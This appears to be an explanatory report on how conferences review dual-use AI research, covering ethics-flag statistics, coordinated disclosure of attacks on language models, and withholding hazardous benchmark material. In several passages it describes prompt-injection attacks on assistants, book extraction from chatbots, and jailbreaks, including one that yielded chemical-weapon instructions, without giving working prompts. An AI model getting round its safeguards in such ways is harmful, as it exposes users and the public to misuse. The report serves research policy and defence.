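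An ethical concern can also get a paper rejected without anyone recording it as the reason. A technical reviewer worried about misuse could give the paper the lowest score, and its rejection would count as an ordinary one. The published numbers of rejections on ethical grounds are therefore minimums.

### Published outcomes

These figures cover all ethical concerns together:

| Conference | Papers considered | Accepted conditionally | Rejected on ethical grounds |
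|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 flagged, with strong technical reviews | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 flagged | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2021, datasets track | 10 flagged | not given | 1, in part |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 flagged, 31 with confirmed issues | not given | not given |
| NAACL 2021 | 30 still in contention after technical review | 7, of which 6 later accepted | at least 1 |

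NeurIPS seems to have rejected papers on ethical grounds much more readily in 2020 than in 2021. All 13 papers flagged in 2020 had strong technical reviews, and NeurIPS rejected four of them (31%) on ethical grounds. The comparable papers in 2021 are the flagged ones that were technically good enough to accept. There were about 43 of these, counting the 16% of flagged papers that NeurIPS accepted and the one it rejected on ethical grounds, so the rejection rate that year was about 2%.

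By 2021 a paper could reach ethics reviewers without the area chair's agreement, so part of the fall probably reflects milder cases being sent to them. The organisers' aims had also changed. Bengio and colleagues described the 2021 reviews as "educational, not prohibitive".

In 2021, the program chairs and ethics chairs rejected only one main-track paper over ethics concerns. They thought its authors could not make the required changes before the deadline for final versions. A paper with an equally serious problem that could be fixed sooner might have been accepted.

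Conditional acceptance is difficult to apply to dual-use papers because it only works if the chairs can ask for a change. In 2020, according to the program chairs' account in Computational Complexity, some authors had to rewrite their broader impact section thoroughly and others had to remove problematic datasets. Authors could similarly be asked to warn a company about an attack or remove working code from the paper. If the finding itself is the hazard, they can't remove the danger without removing the result, so the chairs have to accept the risk or reject the paper.

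In the NeurIPS 2022 datasets track, the ethics chairs classed two of the 31 confirmed issues as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. They didn't report what the track chairs decided about those four. NeurIPS also gave no acceptance figures for flagged papers in that year's main track, and its 2023 account has none for either track.

NAACL's ethics chairs made recommendations on 30 papers, leaving out those that technical reviewers had already marked for rejection or possible rejection. They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four. The program chairs then reported only seven conditional acceptances. They may have been counting only the main track, and some of the papers may have failed on scientific grounds, so the lower number does not necessarily mean that they overruled the ethics chairs.

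More recent figures come from outside the large machine learning conferences. FAccT (2025) received 812 submissions, and reviewers or area chairs flagged 45 of them, most often because a study of human subjects lacked a statement of ethics committee approval. At least one program chair examined each flagged paper, and some authors resolved the concern in their response. The chairs didn't report rejecting any of the 45 on ethical grounds. They desk-rejected 48 submissions for breaking formatting rules or other policies.

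The highest rejection figure comes from USENIX Security, which made ethics sections mandatory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. The figure therefore mostly reflects incomplete submissions rather than judgments that the research was too dangerous to publish.

None of these organisers identified a paper they had rejected because its findings were dangerous. The 2020 chairs gave "undue risk of harm" as an example of a reason to flag a paper, but they did not explain the four rejections. Most of NAACL's conditions concerned research on human subjects and websites' terms of service. The ethical problems in the 2022 datasets track included consent, privacy, biometrics, data scraping and a more general risk of harm. Some of the rejected papers may have been dual-use, but the published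 accounts don't have enough detail to tell.

### What happened to flagged papers at ACL 2024

ACL reported that reviewers flagged 391 papers for ethics concerns at its 2024 conference. About 20 of these were desk-rejected or withdrawn. The ethics chairs sent authors comments on minor issues in about 10 others and selected 75 for full ethics review. Nearly 300 papers, roughly three quarters of those flagged, needed no further action.

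In ACL Rolling Review, authors receive their reviews before choosing whether to commit the paper to a particular conference. The ethics chairs could therefore report both their verdicts and what the authors did next. "Findings" is ACL's companion publication for accepted papers that are not part of the main conference.

| Ethics verdict | Papers | Committed to ACL | Rejected | Accepted to Findings | Accepted to main conference |
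|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Major issues | 27 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Minor issues | 24 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| No issue | 1 | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The verdicts cover only 56 of the 75 papers the chairs had selected. The other 19 may mostly be the papers that dropped out, if the chairs had already selected those for review, but ACL doesn't explain the difference. ACL also counts 27 papers with major issues in its list of verdicts but 26 in its account of what happened to them.

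The largest difference in the table appears before ACL made any decision. Authors committed 79% of the papers with minor issues but only about 27% of those with major ones. Some may have withheld their papers because of the ethics review, but others may have decided to revise after poor technical reviews, so the difference can't be attributed to ethics alone.

ACL accepted 12 of the 19 committed papers with minor ethics issues and three of the seven with major ones. With so few papers, that gap could easily be due to chance. The ethics chairs explained that they had repeated the ethics review in their feedback to the authors, and that the three acceptances were based on the authors' responses and the senior area chairs' recommendations. The program chairs also checked whether accepted papers reflected the ethics review, for example in their discussion sections.

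Attacks on language models were a prominent theme among the reviewed papers, so the table almost certainly includes some dual-use papers. ACL did not break down the verdicts by theme, so readers cannot tell whether attack papers did better or worse than papers with badly documented data.

### Why flagged papers were accepted less often in 2021

In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of the 265 papers flagged for ethics concerns, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, it would have accepted about 68 of them instead of about 42. NeurIPS formally rejected only one flagged paper on ethical grounds, so formal rejections explain only one paper of that difference.

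Withdrawals explain only some of the difference. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers and 20% of all submissions, and without those papers the acceptance rates are about 23% for flagged papers and 32% overall. The real gap is also wider than the published one, because the 25.6% overall rate includes papers that NeurIPS desk-rejected for formatting violations or that authors withdrew before review. Those papers had little chance of being flagged.

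A more important explanation is that reviewers flag weak papers more often, including when they mistakenly treat poor presentation or plagiarism as grounds for an ethics flag. NeurIPS would have rejected many of these papers anyway. Careless authors may also be more likely to make both scientific and ethical mistakes.

Flags may still have affected acceptance. Ethics reviewers joined the discussion of each flagged paper, and their comments might have swayed an area chair deciding a close case. To measure the effect, the organisers would have to compare flagged papers with unflagged ones of the same quality.

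The 2021 consistency experiment offers a way to separate the effect of an ethics flag from the quality of the paper. Two committees reviewed each paper and made separate decisions, and in 39 cases only one of them flagged the paper. If the committees that flagged these papers accepted fewer of them than the other committees did, the quality of the papers could not explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues do not report that comparison. Even if they had, a flag might partly reflect a harsh committee, and a sample of 39 papers could reveal only a large effect.

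### Whether to refuse a sound paper

The organisers have mostly opposed using ethics review to reject papers. Bengio and colleagues wrote that they aimed to prompt reflection, not to police submissions. The 2022 chairs argued for norms to educate authors about dual uses "rather than to impose penalties" for technically important work. As of 2026, NeurIPS still tells volunteers that the process is neither disciplinary nor punitive.

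NAACL's ethics chairs argued in 2021 that it made no sense to divide papers into ethical and unethical ones, and that no process could catch every paper somebody might consider unethical. They therefore thought a punitive process would be counterproductive and preferred to help authors improve. This argument is convincing for a paper that fails to report annotators' pay, but weaker for one that presents a working attack, because better writing doesn't make the attack less useful to a criminal.

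NeurIPS has also been unclear about whether it can reject a sound paper on ethical grounds alone. The 2020 call for papers allowed such rejections, but people were still raising the question in the public reviews two years later, and the ethics chairs left it for discussion at the conference.

One argument for refusing a paper is that acceptance gives it attention and legitimacy. Nishi and colleagues argue that major conferences shape which research receives both, and so share responsibility for what they accept and promote. Refusal does little to contain a finding that is already online as a preprint, so its main benefit would be to discourage similar projects. Some security researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues also considered denying publication to unethical work an important goal.

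There is some evidence that reflection alone doesn't lead authors to take precautions. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks. Authors recognised the potential for dual use in 31 of the papers (57%) but reported concrete countermeasures in only 15%. They released source code or prompts in half of the papers.

Authors who recognised the danger were much more likely to offer general defensive advice than those who did not (52% against 9%). They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Some authors may have taken precautions that they didn't report. Still, an educational process has to do more than get authors to acknowledge misuse, because many already did so without reporting any further action.

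Pedro Domingos, a retired University of Washington computer scientist, made the best-known objection on grounds of academic freedom. In December 2020, as GeekWire reported, he called it "alarming" that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews. He asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias and why it was policing ethics at all. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of responsible AI at Accenture, replied that qualitative methods are rigorous too and that ethical assessment can be consistent. The leaders of Domingos's former department wrote that potential harm does not necessarily negate the value of research, but that nobody should be excused from considering it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called ethical consideration "absolutely essential" but agreed with Domingos that online attacks were suppressing the free exchange of ideas.

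Domingos was mainly concerned with political disputes about bias. His Spectator opinion piece, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), quotes the NeurIPS rule up to the words "unfair bias". The rest of the rule, reproduced in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, covers work whose primary purpose is harm or injury. His complaint about ideology applies much less to that part, because people with very different politics can agree that a recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous.

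A version of his objection does apply to dual-use papers. If reviewers often disagree about whether a paper has an ethical problem, as they did in 2021, a rejection may depend on who reviewed the paper. That is unfair to authors even if nobody has an ideological motive. Conferences could reduce this unfairness by publishing their reasons for each rejection, though for a hazardous paper the explanation might draw attention to the hazard. Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity, raised a similar worry about the four papers rejected in 2020 under criteria that outsiders could not see.

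The 2022 NeurIPS chairs also worried about applying one standard worldwide. They did not require review board approval, because laws and ethical norms differ between countries and researchers in some places have no board to grant it. This is a strong reason not to reject a paper for lacking approval, but a weaker reason to accept a hazardous one, because a working attack can do the same damage wherever it was developed. However, countries disagree about whether some work, such as tools for evading censorship, is harmful.

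NAACL's program chairs concluded that a conference committee was the wrong body to enforce ethical standards, because it sees a study only after the researchers have finished and has too little time to discuss it with them. They wanted university review boards to take over most of the work, and suggested that ACL set up a standing board for authors who have no university board. Earlier review would also help with dual-use research, but most university boards would need new expertise and a remit beyond protecting research subjects.

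Stricter rules could also produce worse ethics sections. Several experienced researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues warned that over-regulation would lead to a backlash and to mere compliance, with authors asking language models to write the section. The interviews ran from April 2025 to January 2026, after the USENIX rejections. A sample of 20 volunteers can't show how common this behaviour is.

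### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides in this dispute need a way to judge whether a particular paper would do more harm than good. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for part of that judgement: whether publishing a result would increase misuse by helping attackers or reduce it by helping defenders.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they could have discovered the result themselves or learned it from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't understand the paper or lack the resources to use it. The attackers who benefit most are therefore in between, skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

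How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people would then work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to put into use everywhere.

Software flaws do well on this test. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well find the same flaw without help. These facts support the usual practice in computer security, which is to publish a flaw once the company has had time to prepare a patch.

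Publishing an attack helps defenders less in other fields than in software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, which can't be done over the internet like a software update. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours protect themselves.

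Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. This exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no company can patch. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening calls could require surveillance and produce false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research would.

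This conclusion doesn't settle whether a conference should refuse such papers. Shevlane and Dafoe left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, which could outweigh an increase in misuse. They were responding to the 2019 argument over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI initially withheld for fear of mass-produced fake text, and their examples are mostly of people using AI against society. An attack on a commercial chatbot is closer to a software flaw because the chatbot has an owner who can try to fix the weakness, though this may be difficult if it comes from how all such systems work.

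The framework is still useful to a program chair because different parts of a paper help different people. Code mostly helps attackers with little skill, since experts could rebuild it from the text. A trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. In the invented benchmark's case, developers and governments would learn from the results how capable current agents are at cyberattack tasks, while the team's ready-made agent would mainly help people who can run a program but couldn't write it. A chair who used the framework might therefore accept the paper, including its results, on condition that the team withheld the agent.

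Authors often argue that rejecting a paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But a program chair decides for only one conference, and authors can submit a rejected paper to another with different rules. Hantke and colleagues found that ethics policies also differ among security conferences, and proposed a shared body to coordinate them.

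## Attack papers and disclosure to the owners of vulnerable systems

When a paper describes an attack on a system that has an owner, the program chairs can ask whether the authors followed responsible disclosure, which security researchers also call coordinated disclosure.

Attacks published without proper notice to the vulnerable system's owner were among the most common issues in the 2021 ethics reviews at NeurIPS. Bengio and colleagues didn't publish a count, so readers can't tell whether the problem has become rarer since.

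In 2024, attacks on language models were a prominent theme in the papers that ACL's ethics chairs reviewed. The chairs advised authors to state the purpose of such research, seek legal guidance before starting, plan how to protect data, and notify companies before publication to give them an opportunity to fix the flaw.

The chairs added that "publication can proceed even if the vulnerabilities are remediated". They probably meant "not remediated", since a fix would give little reason to hold a paper back. If so, the advice matches the usual practice in computer security, where the owner gets time to act but cannot block publication.

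### The five steps and what a conference can check

In a typical disclosure, researchers find a flaw, notify the owner, agree on a waiting period, let the owner fix the flaw and then publish.

The date of discovery matters because, as USENIX reasons in its 2026 guidelines, researchers who keep quiet about a flaw leave people exposed to any adversary who finds it independently. Authors don't have to give this date in the paper, so reviewers would have to ask for it.

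Authors send the vulnerable system's owner enough detail to reproduce the attack. If a flaw is widespread, USENIX suggests using a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It also tells authors to state in the paper whom they notified and what happened. Reviewers can see whether the statement is there, but only someone who knows the authors' names can confirm it with the owner.

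A common waiting period is 90 days. Reviewers can calculate whether it has ended if the authors state the date they notified the owner.

Once the owner reports a fix, the authors can repeat their experiments. The invented team that attacked email assistants did this and found that its success rate had fallen from 58% to 3%. A repeated test is better evidence of a fix than a company's announcement because reviewers can examine how the authors ran it.

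At the last step, the authors decide how much detail to print, and the conference decides when to release its copy. USENIX lets authors request an embargo on accepted papers. For the 2027 symposium, final papers from the first round are due by January 14, and an embargo would delay publication until August 11. That gives a company almost seven more months to fix the flaw, provided the authors don't post the paper elsewhere.

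The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has stricter rules on timing. For 2027, authors must describe in the submission what they have done or plan to do about any vulnerability. They must notify the vulnerable system's owner by the deadline for responding to reviewers, and the chairs will consider a later date only in exceptional cases. The symposium doesn't accept papers conditionally, so reviewers can treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject.

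Other security conferences rely more on authors to recognise ethical concerns. In its 2027 *Call for Papers*, AsiaCCS asks for an ethics appendix only if a submission may raise such concerns.

NeurIPS refers authors to the system owner's disclosure procedure and sets no deadline of its own. But it can accept papers conditionally, so its program chairs could make notifying the owner a condition of acceptance. Bengio and colleagues don't report whether any of the eight conditional acceptances in 2021 involved disclosure.

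### Anonymous review and fixed deadlines

The best proof of disclosure is usually the correspondence with the company, but it includes the authors' names. Public records can also identify them, so the IEEE symposium tells authors to leave out full CVE identifiers (the catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities), which a reviewer could use to look up who reported the flaw.

If a NeurIPS reviewer doubts that authors contacted the company, the authors can only state that they sent the report. They can't upload files with their response, identify themselves or include links, except for a link to anonymous code that a reviewer has requested. The program chairs could ask for the correspondence in confidence.

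Confidentiality creates another problem if the authors haven't reported the flaw to anyone. NeurIPS defines conflicts of interest mainly by links to the authors, so a reviewer may work for the company whose product the paper attacks. That reviewer could not warn colleagues about the flaw, because NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share anything from a submission.

The review calendar is also too short for a disclosure that starts during review. In 2026, the main period for ethics reviews at NeurIPS ended on July 20. If an ethics reviewer told authors that day to report a flaw to a company, a 90-day wait would last until October 18, more than two months after the emergency period for ethics reviews ended. The program chairs could confirm that the authors had sent the report, but might have to decide on the paper before learning whether the company had fixed the flaw.

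When authors disclose an attack early, another team may publish the same attack while they wait. NeurIPS reduces this risk by generally not rejecting a 2026 submission because of similar work that appeared online after March 1, but earlier work can still count against the submission.

Preprints make it harder to control when an attack becomes public, and USENIX, the IEEE symposium and NeurIPS all allow them during review. If reviewers ask for a longer wait once a preprint is online, the delay protects only the details missing from the preprint.

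### Three recorded disclosures

Three recent attack papers give enough dates to follow the disclosure process. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) covers AI assistants, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) covers chatbots that reproduce copyrighted books, and *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) covers systems that let AI agents trade.

| Paper | Companies notified | Recorded dates | Outcome |
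|---|---|---|---|
| *Invitation Is All You Need!* | Google | Meeting on March 6, 2025; company statement on June 26 | Google said it had deployed several defences |
| *Extracting books from production language models* | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI | Notice on September 9, 2025; wait ended on December 9 | Three companies acknowledged the notice; the method still worked on some systems |
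| *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* | CoralOS, Fetch.ai, Google | Notice on July 6, 2026; embargo until October 4 | Google's program declined the reports; the other replies were pending when the preprint appeared |

The first case went well for both sides. Google asked for 90 days, and 112 days passed between its meeting with the researchers and its statement. In the statement, Google thanked the researchers and said that it had started a "high-priority effort" to speed up its defences. But Google wrote the statement for inclusion in the paper and had an interest in appearing responsive. The statement lists the defences but not how often the attacks still succeeded.

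In the second case, the authors waited the full period and tested the systems again. Anthropic had removed one affected group of models, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series, from its chat interface, though companies often retire old models for other reasons. The authors published in January 2026, even though their method still worked on some systems. If a conference had required a complete fix before publication, any one of the four companies could have blocked the paper by not fixing its system.

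The commerce paper appeared as a preprint during the embargo, without the exploits or the exact location of the flaws. The researchers planned to release both afterwards. When Google's reward program for open-source software declined their reports, they filed security advisories separately. A reviewer who asked only whether the owner had accepted the report would have counted this as a failed disclosure, although the researchers had notified all three companies on the same day.

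These cases don't show how common disclosure is, because authors who record their dates are probably more careful than most.

### Flaws shared by many models

A weakness in a language model often affects products from several companies, which makes disclosure more complicated than when one company owns the vulnerable product. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 models from major providers for a flaw that can reveal the topic of an encrypted conversation. The paper calls the flaw an industry-wide vulnerability, and some providers introduced initial countermeasures after McDonald and Bar Or disclosed it. Both work at Microsoft, one of the affected providers.

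When products from several companies share a flaw, companies that need more time to fix it want a longer wait before disclosure, while users of the other products may already have a fix. A company that announces its fix early may also reveal the flaw in its competitors' products.

Researchers usually have to contact every affected company themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields. The organisations that receive reports don't normally pass them on. When researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws they had found in several companies' models, the answer was often to use several systems, each with its own requirements.

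For years, some companies had no suitable procedure for receiving reports of flaws in their models. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a private model through its public interface. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say clearly that they accepted reports of such flaws. Companies were much quicker to accept reports of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

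Jailbreaks are still difficult to report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore such reports for fear of legal liability, since a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them. This is speculation, and an understaffed safety team could also fail to respond.

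OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that these agreements don't clearly allow researchers to warn a second company about the same flaw.

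The NeurIPS rule works badly in this situation. Authors who follow the owner's procedure, as NeurIPS tells them to, may give up the right to publish the paper. If the owner has no procedure, the rule provides no alternative. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model suits researchers better, because anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing.

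Disclosure can also put researchers at risk. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and legal protections for security research may not clearly cover it. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let people report anonymously. A conference that requires disclosure may therefore be asking authors to tell a company that they broke its rules.

### Partial fixes and open weights

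Unlike typical software patches, defences for language models often only make an attack less effective. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their own attack, and each reduced the leak without stopping it.

Companies and researchers disagree about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong solution because the problem "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims may be true, since a developer can block one class quickly and remain vulnerable to others. Research by one of these two researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models.

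Reviewers of these papers should ask how much the attack's success rate has fallen, because there may be no clear answer to whether the company has fixed the flaw. They should also ask whether the authors changed the attack after the company responded, since a filter trained on the reported examples may stop those but miss slightly different ones.

The problem is harder with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, raised this problem after the US government evaluated the cyberattack skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. *Policy Pulse* concluded that disclosure programs must now account for "uncontrolled fine-tunes", modified versions that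 other people have trained further.

Notifying the developer of an open-weight model about an attack on its safeguards is useful because companies that offer the model as an online service can add filters around it. But people who want harmful answers can run their own copy and have no reason to install a fix, so a waiting period before publication can't protect anyone from them. The details included in the paper may therefore matter more than the length of the delay.

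### Proposals for sharing reports

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) calls for better protection for outside researchers and a shared system for reporting flaws. It announces *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper that proposes coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies subscribe to reports by topic, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Companies that host copies of an open-weight model could subscribe in the same way.

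Longpre and colleagues have since built such a reporting tool, also named FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher can fill in one form and send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. This removes much of the repeated work, but companies can still ignore the reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse with a larger role. It would judge how severe a jailbreak is, notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researchers publish. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988.

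A clearinghouse could also help with anonymous review, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't propose this. It could confirm to the program chairs that it had received a report and tell them when the embargo would end. Reviewers would then have a reliable date without learning the authors' names, and a reviewer employed by an affected company would know that the company had been warned.

### Whether publication prompts defences

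Some researchers would rather publish quickly because companies can ignore a private report. Publication lets other researchers develop defences, makes customers aware of the risk and puts pressure on the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think pressure explains why Anthropic's cyber program is more open than its program for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic set up the cyber program after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

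The Google case partly supports this argument, but it also shows that a company may act before publication. Google described its new defences in June 2025, and the paper came out in August. Google may have acted because it expected publication or because the report was useful. Either way, the authors didn't have to release the attack first.

Immediate publication is also hard to defend when a flaw is dangerous and no fix is ready, as Shevlane and Dafoe's framework implies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who strongly criticise corporate secrecy, agree that researchers shouldn't publish a powerful jailbreak before developers can block it. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential and let researchers describe the work in general terms once a fix is in place or the waiting period has ended.

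For most attacks on commercial systems, a fixed waiting period is a reasonable compromise. It gives the company time to respond but doesn't let it suppress the paper by refusing to act. Conferences could adopt this rule by asking when the companies were notified, how they replied and whether the attack still worked when tested again, without requiring that it has stopped working. The rule would need an exception for attacks that could help someone cause mass casualties, because those details would still be dangerous to publish after a 90-day wait.

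## Reviewing dangerous-capability papers when material is withheld

A waiting period before publication helps only if somebody can use the time to fix the flaw. For a dangerous-capability paper, there may be nobody who can, so the usual precaution is to withhold material such as the test questions, the code or the model weights. But reviewers need that material to check the finding, and other researchers need it to repeat the work.

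### Release and reproducibility at NeurIPS

The code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook asks for both caution and openness in the same list of measures:

| | Responsible release | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Models with a high risk of misuse or dual use | Any submitted work |
| Authors should | Release the model with safeguards that allow controlled use | Provide enough information for others to reproduce the results |
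| Examples | A code of conduct that users must accept | Code or a description of it, data, model weights, details of the computers used |

Authors can sometimes withhold dangerous code and still meet NeurIPS's reproducibility requirements, because the conference accepts a description in place of the code. This works when the main danger is a finished tool that unskilled people could run, but not when the finding itself is hazardous. If a description is complete enough for someone to reproduce a dangerous laboratory protocol, it is also complete enough for someone to misuse.

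The review form favours openness. The top score requires exceptionally strong reproducibility, and inadequate reproducibility is an example reason for a score of 2 ("reject"). NeurIPS also suggests that authors might submit code reviewers can't run because it needs special hardware or depends on commercial software, but it doesn't mention danger. Although these reasons are only examples, authors who withhold code for safety have no rule to cite and must persuade their reviewers.

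The NeurIPS main track doesn't require code, but the evaluations and datasets track, where a capability benchmark would normally go, is stricter. For that track, NeurIPS (2026) requires that reviewers and chairs be able to open datasets and code at submission without asking the lead researcher, and it may desk-reject papers that don't comply. If a paper is accepted, its authors must make the data and code public by the deadline for final versions. A team with a hazardous benchmark can't safely avoid these rules by submitting to the main track, because NeurIPS warns that papers outside a track's scope risk desk rejection.

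In its FAQ for the track, NeurIPS (2026) allows restricted access to a dataset only in rare cases. The approval procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly and stay in place for many years. NeurIPS's example is PhysioNet, a source of medical data that anyone can use after learning how to handle it and agreeing to the rules. These conditions suit patient records but are poorly suited to a set of questions about pathogens, because access would be restricted to keep most of the public out, and checking an applicant's employer and reasons takes time.

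NeurIPS can desk-reject papers that misuse this exception, but it also treats missing access controls as an ethical concern, as in its child-safety example.

NeurIPS also lets authors keep some test questions private, for example to stop developers from training models on them, provided that the public part is the paper's main contribution. A biology team could publish questions on ordinary laboratory problems and withhold the dangerous ones. Reviewers could then assess the public questions normally, but any conclusion about weapons would rest on questions they couldn't see.

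Authors can also give reviewers a private link to a dataset, but only until the final version is due. If the dataset isn't public by then, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference. It may also remove a paper whose dataset has changed so much that the reviews no longer apply. So if an ethics reviewer advises a team to delete the most dangerous questions from its dataset, the team would be wise to ask the chairs first.

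### What reviewers can check from limited material

An invented study shows what a reviewer can learn without seeing everything. A team tests whether a chatbot helps untrained people plan work with a dangerous pathogen, a kind of help researchers call "uplift". The team gives 20 people the chatbot and the internet, and another 20 only the internet. Five people with the chatbot complete the planning task, compared with three without it. The team concludes that the chatbot gives no meaningful help with biological weapons.

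A reviewer can reject that conclusion from the summary alone. The success rates are 25% and 15%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20) = 0.10 ± 0.25

The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −15 to +35 percentage points. The approximation is rough for such small groups, but the results are compatible with a chatbot that raises the success rate from 15% to 50%. Even if both groups had succeeded 15% of the time, the team would have needed about 100 people in each group to rule out an increase of 10 points.

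The summary should also state which version of the chatbot the team used, whether its safeguards were on and how long participants had to do the task. Reviewers can't tell from the summary whether the task involved the difficult parts of making a weapon, or whether the graders marked the answers correctly.

A sample of the withheld material can help reviewers. A biologist could read a few tasks and graded answers and judge whether they were realistic. The result depends on who picks the sample, because authors will naturally show their best work. If 10% of a large question set had wrong answers, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), but a sample picked by the authors gives no such assurance. The program chairs could choose the question numbers after the authors had submitted the full list. If sharing even a few questions were too dangerous,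 the authors could show harmless ones in the same format, but a reviewer could then check only the format and the grading method.

A reviewer with confidential access to everything could check every task for errors and regrade the answers. NeurIPS already forbids reviewers from sharing such files, but it relies on several volunteers to keep their word, and they may have copies on their own computers. For restricted datasets, NeurIPS suggests that authors create one account and share its login with all the reviewers. This protects the reviewers' anonymity, but the authors can't tell who opened the files.

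NeurIPS also advises reviewers to run code in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, in case it contains security vulnerabilities. This precaution is especially sensible for an agent that carries out cyberattacks. But main-track reviewers don't have to read supplementary material, so authors who upload hazardous files may risk a leak without having the files reviewed.

### Review records of dangerous-capability papers

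The reviews of flagged papers would show how authors and reviewers settle these conflicts in practice. Of the three main conferences, only ICLR releases all its reviews, according to Nishi and colleagues. ICML, like NeurIPS, releases rejected papers only if the authors agree. In its 2024 guidelines, NeurIPS said it lets authors keep ethics reviews private "to minimize exposure risks". Keeping these reviews private avoids drawing attention to a hazard but also prevents outsiders from learning how the conference dealt with it.

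Nishi and colleagues don't identify any dangerous-capability papers among the flagged ICLR submissions they collected. Of the 25 review histories they read in full, four involved harmful applications and six involved privacy, security and safety. In at least one of the 25, the reviewer who stressed ethics scored the paper higher (6) than reviewers who hadn't flagged it (4 or 5). Nishi and colleagues have published the code they used to collect the submissions, so another researcher could use it to look for dangerous-capability papers.

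ICLR accepted at least two relevant benchmarks for its 2025 conference, and both papers give reasons for releasing their material. It is unconfirmed whether reviewers flagged either paper, since the papers' public descriptions don't cover the reviews, but their pages on OpenReview, which hosts ICLR's reviews, should show this.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built Cybench, a benchmark of cyberattack skills, and released their code and the details of all their runs. Its 40 tasks come from four hacking competitions, in which players break into practice systems. The researchers wrote that their tests had not revealed significant risks and that public code would help security more than harm it, partly because others could use it to track the skills of new models.

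Other researchers can check this reasoning because the runs are public. But the tests covered only the models available at the time, and anyone can later connect the code to a stronger model. If that made the code dangerous, Zhang and colleagues couldn't withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

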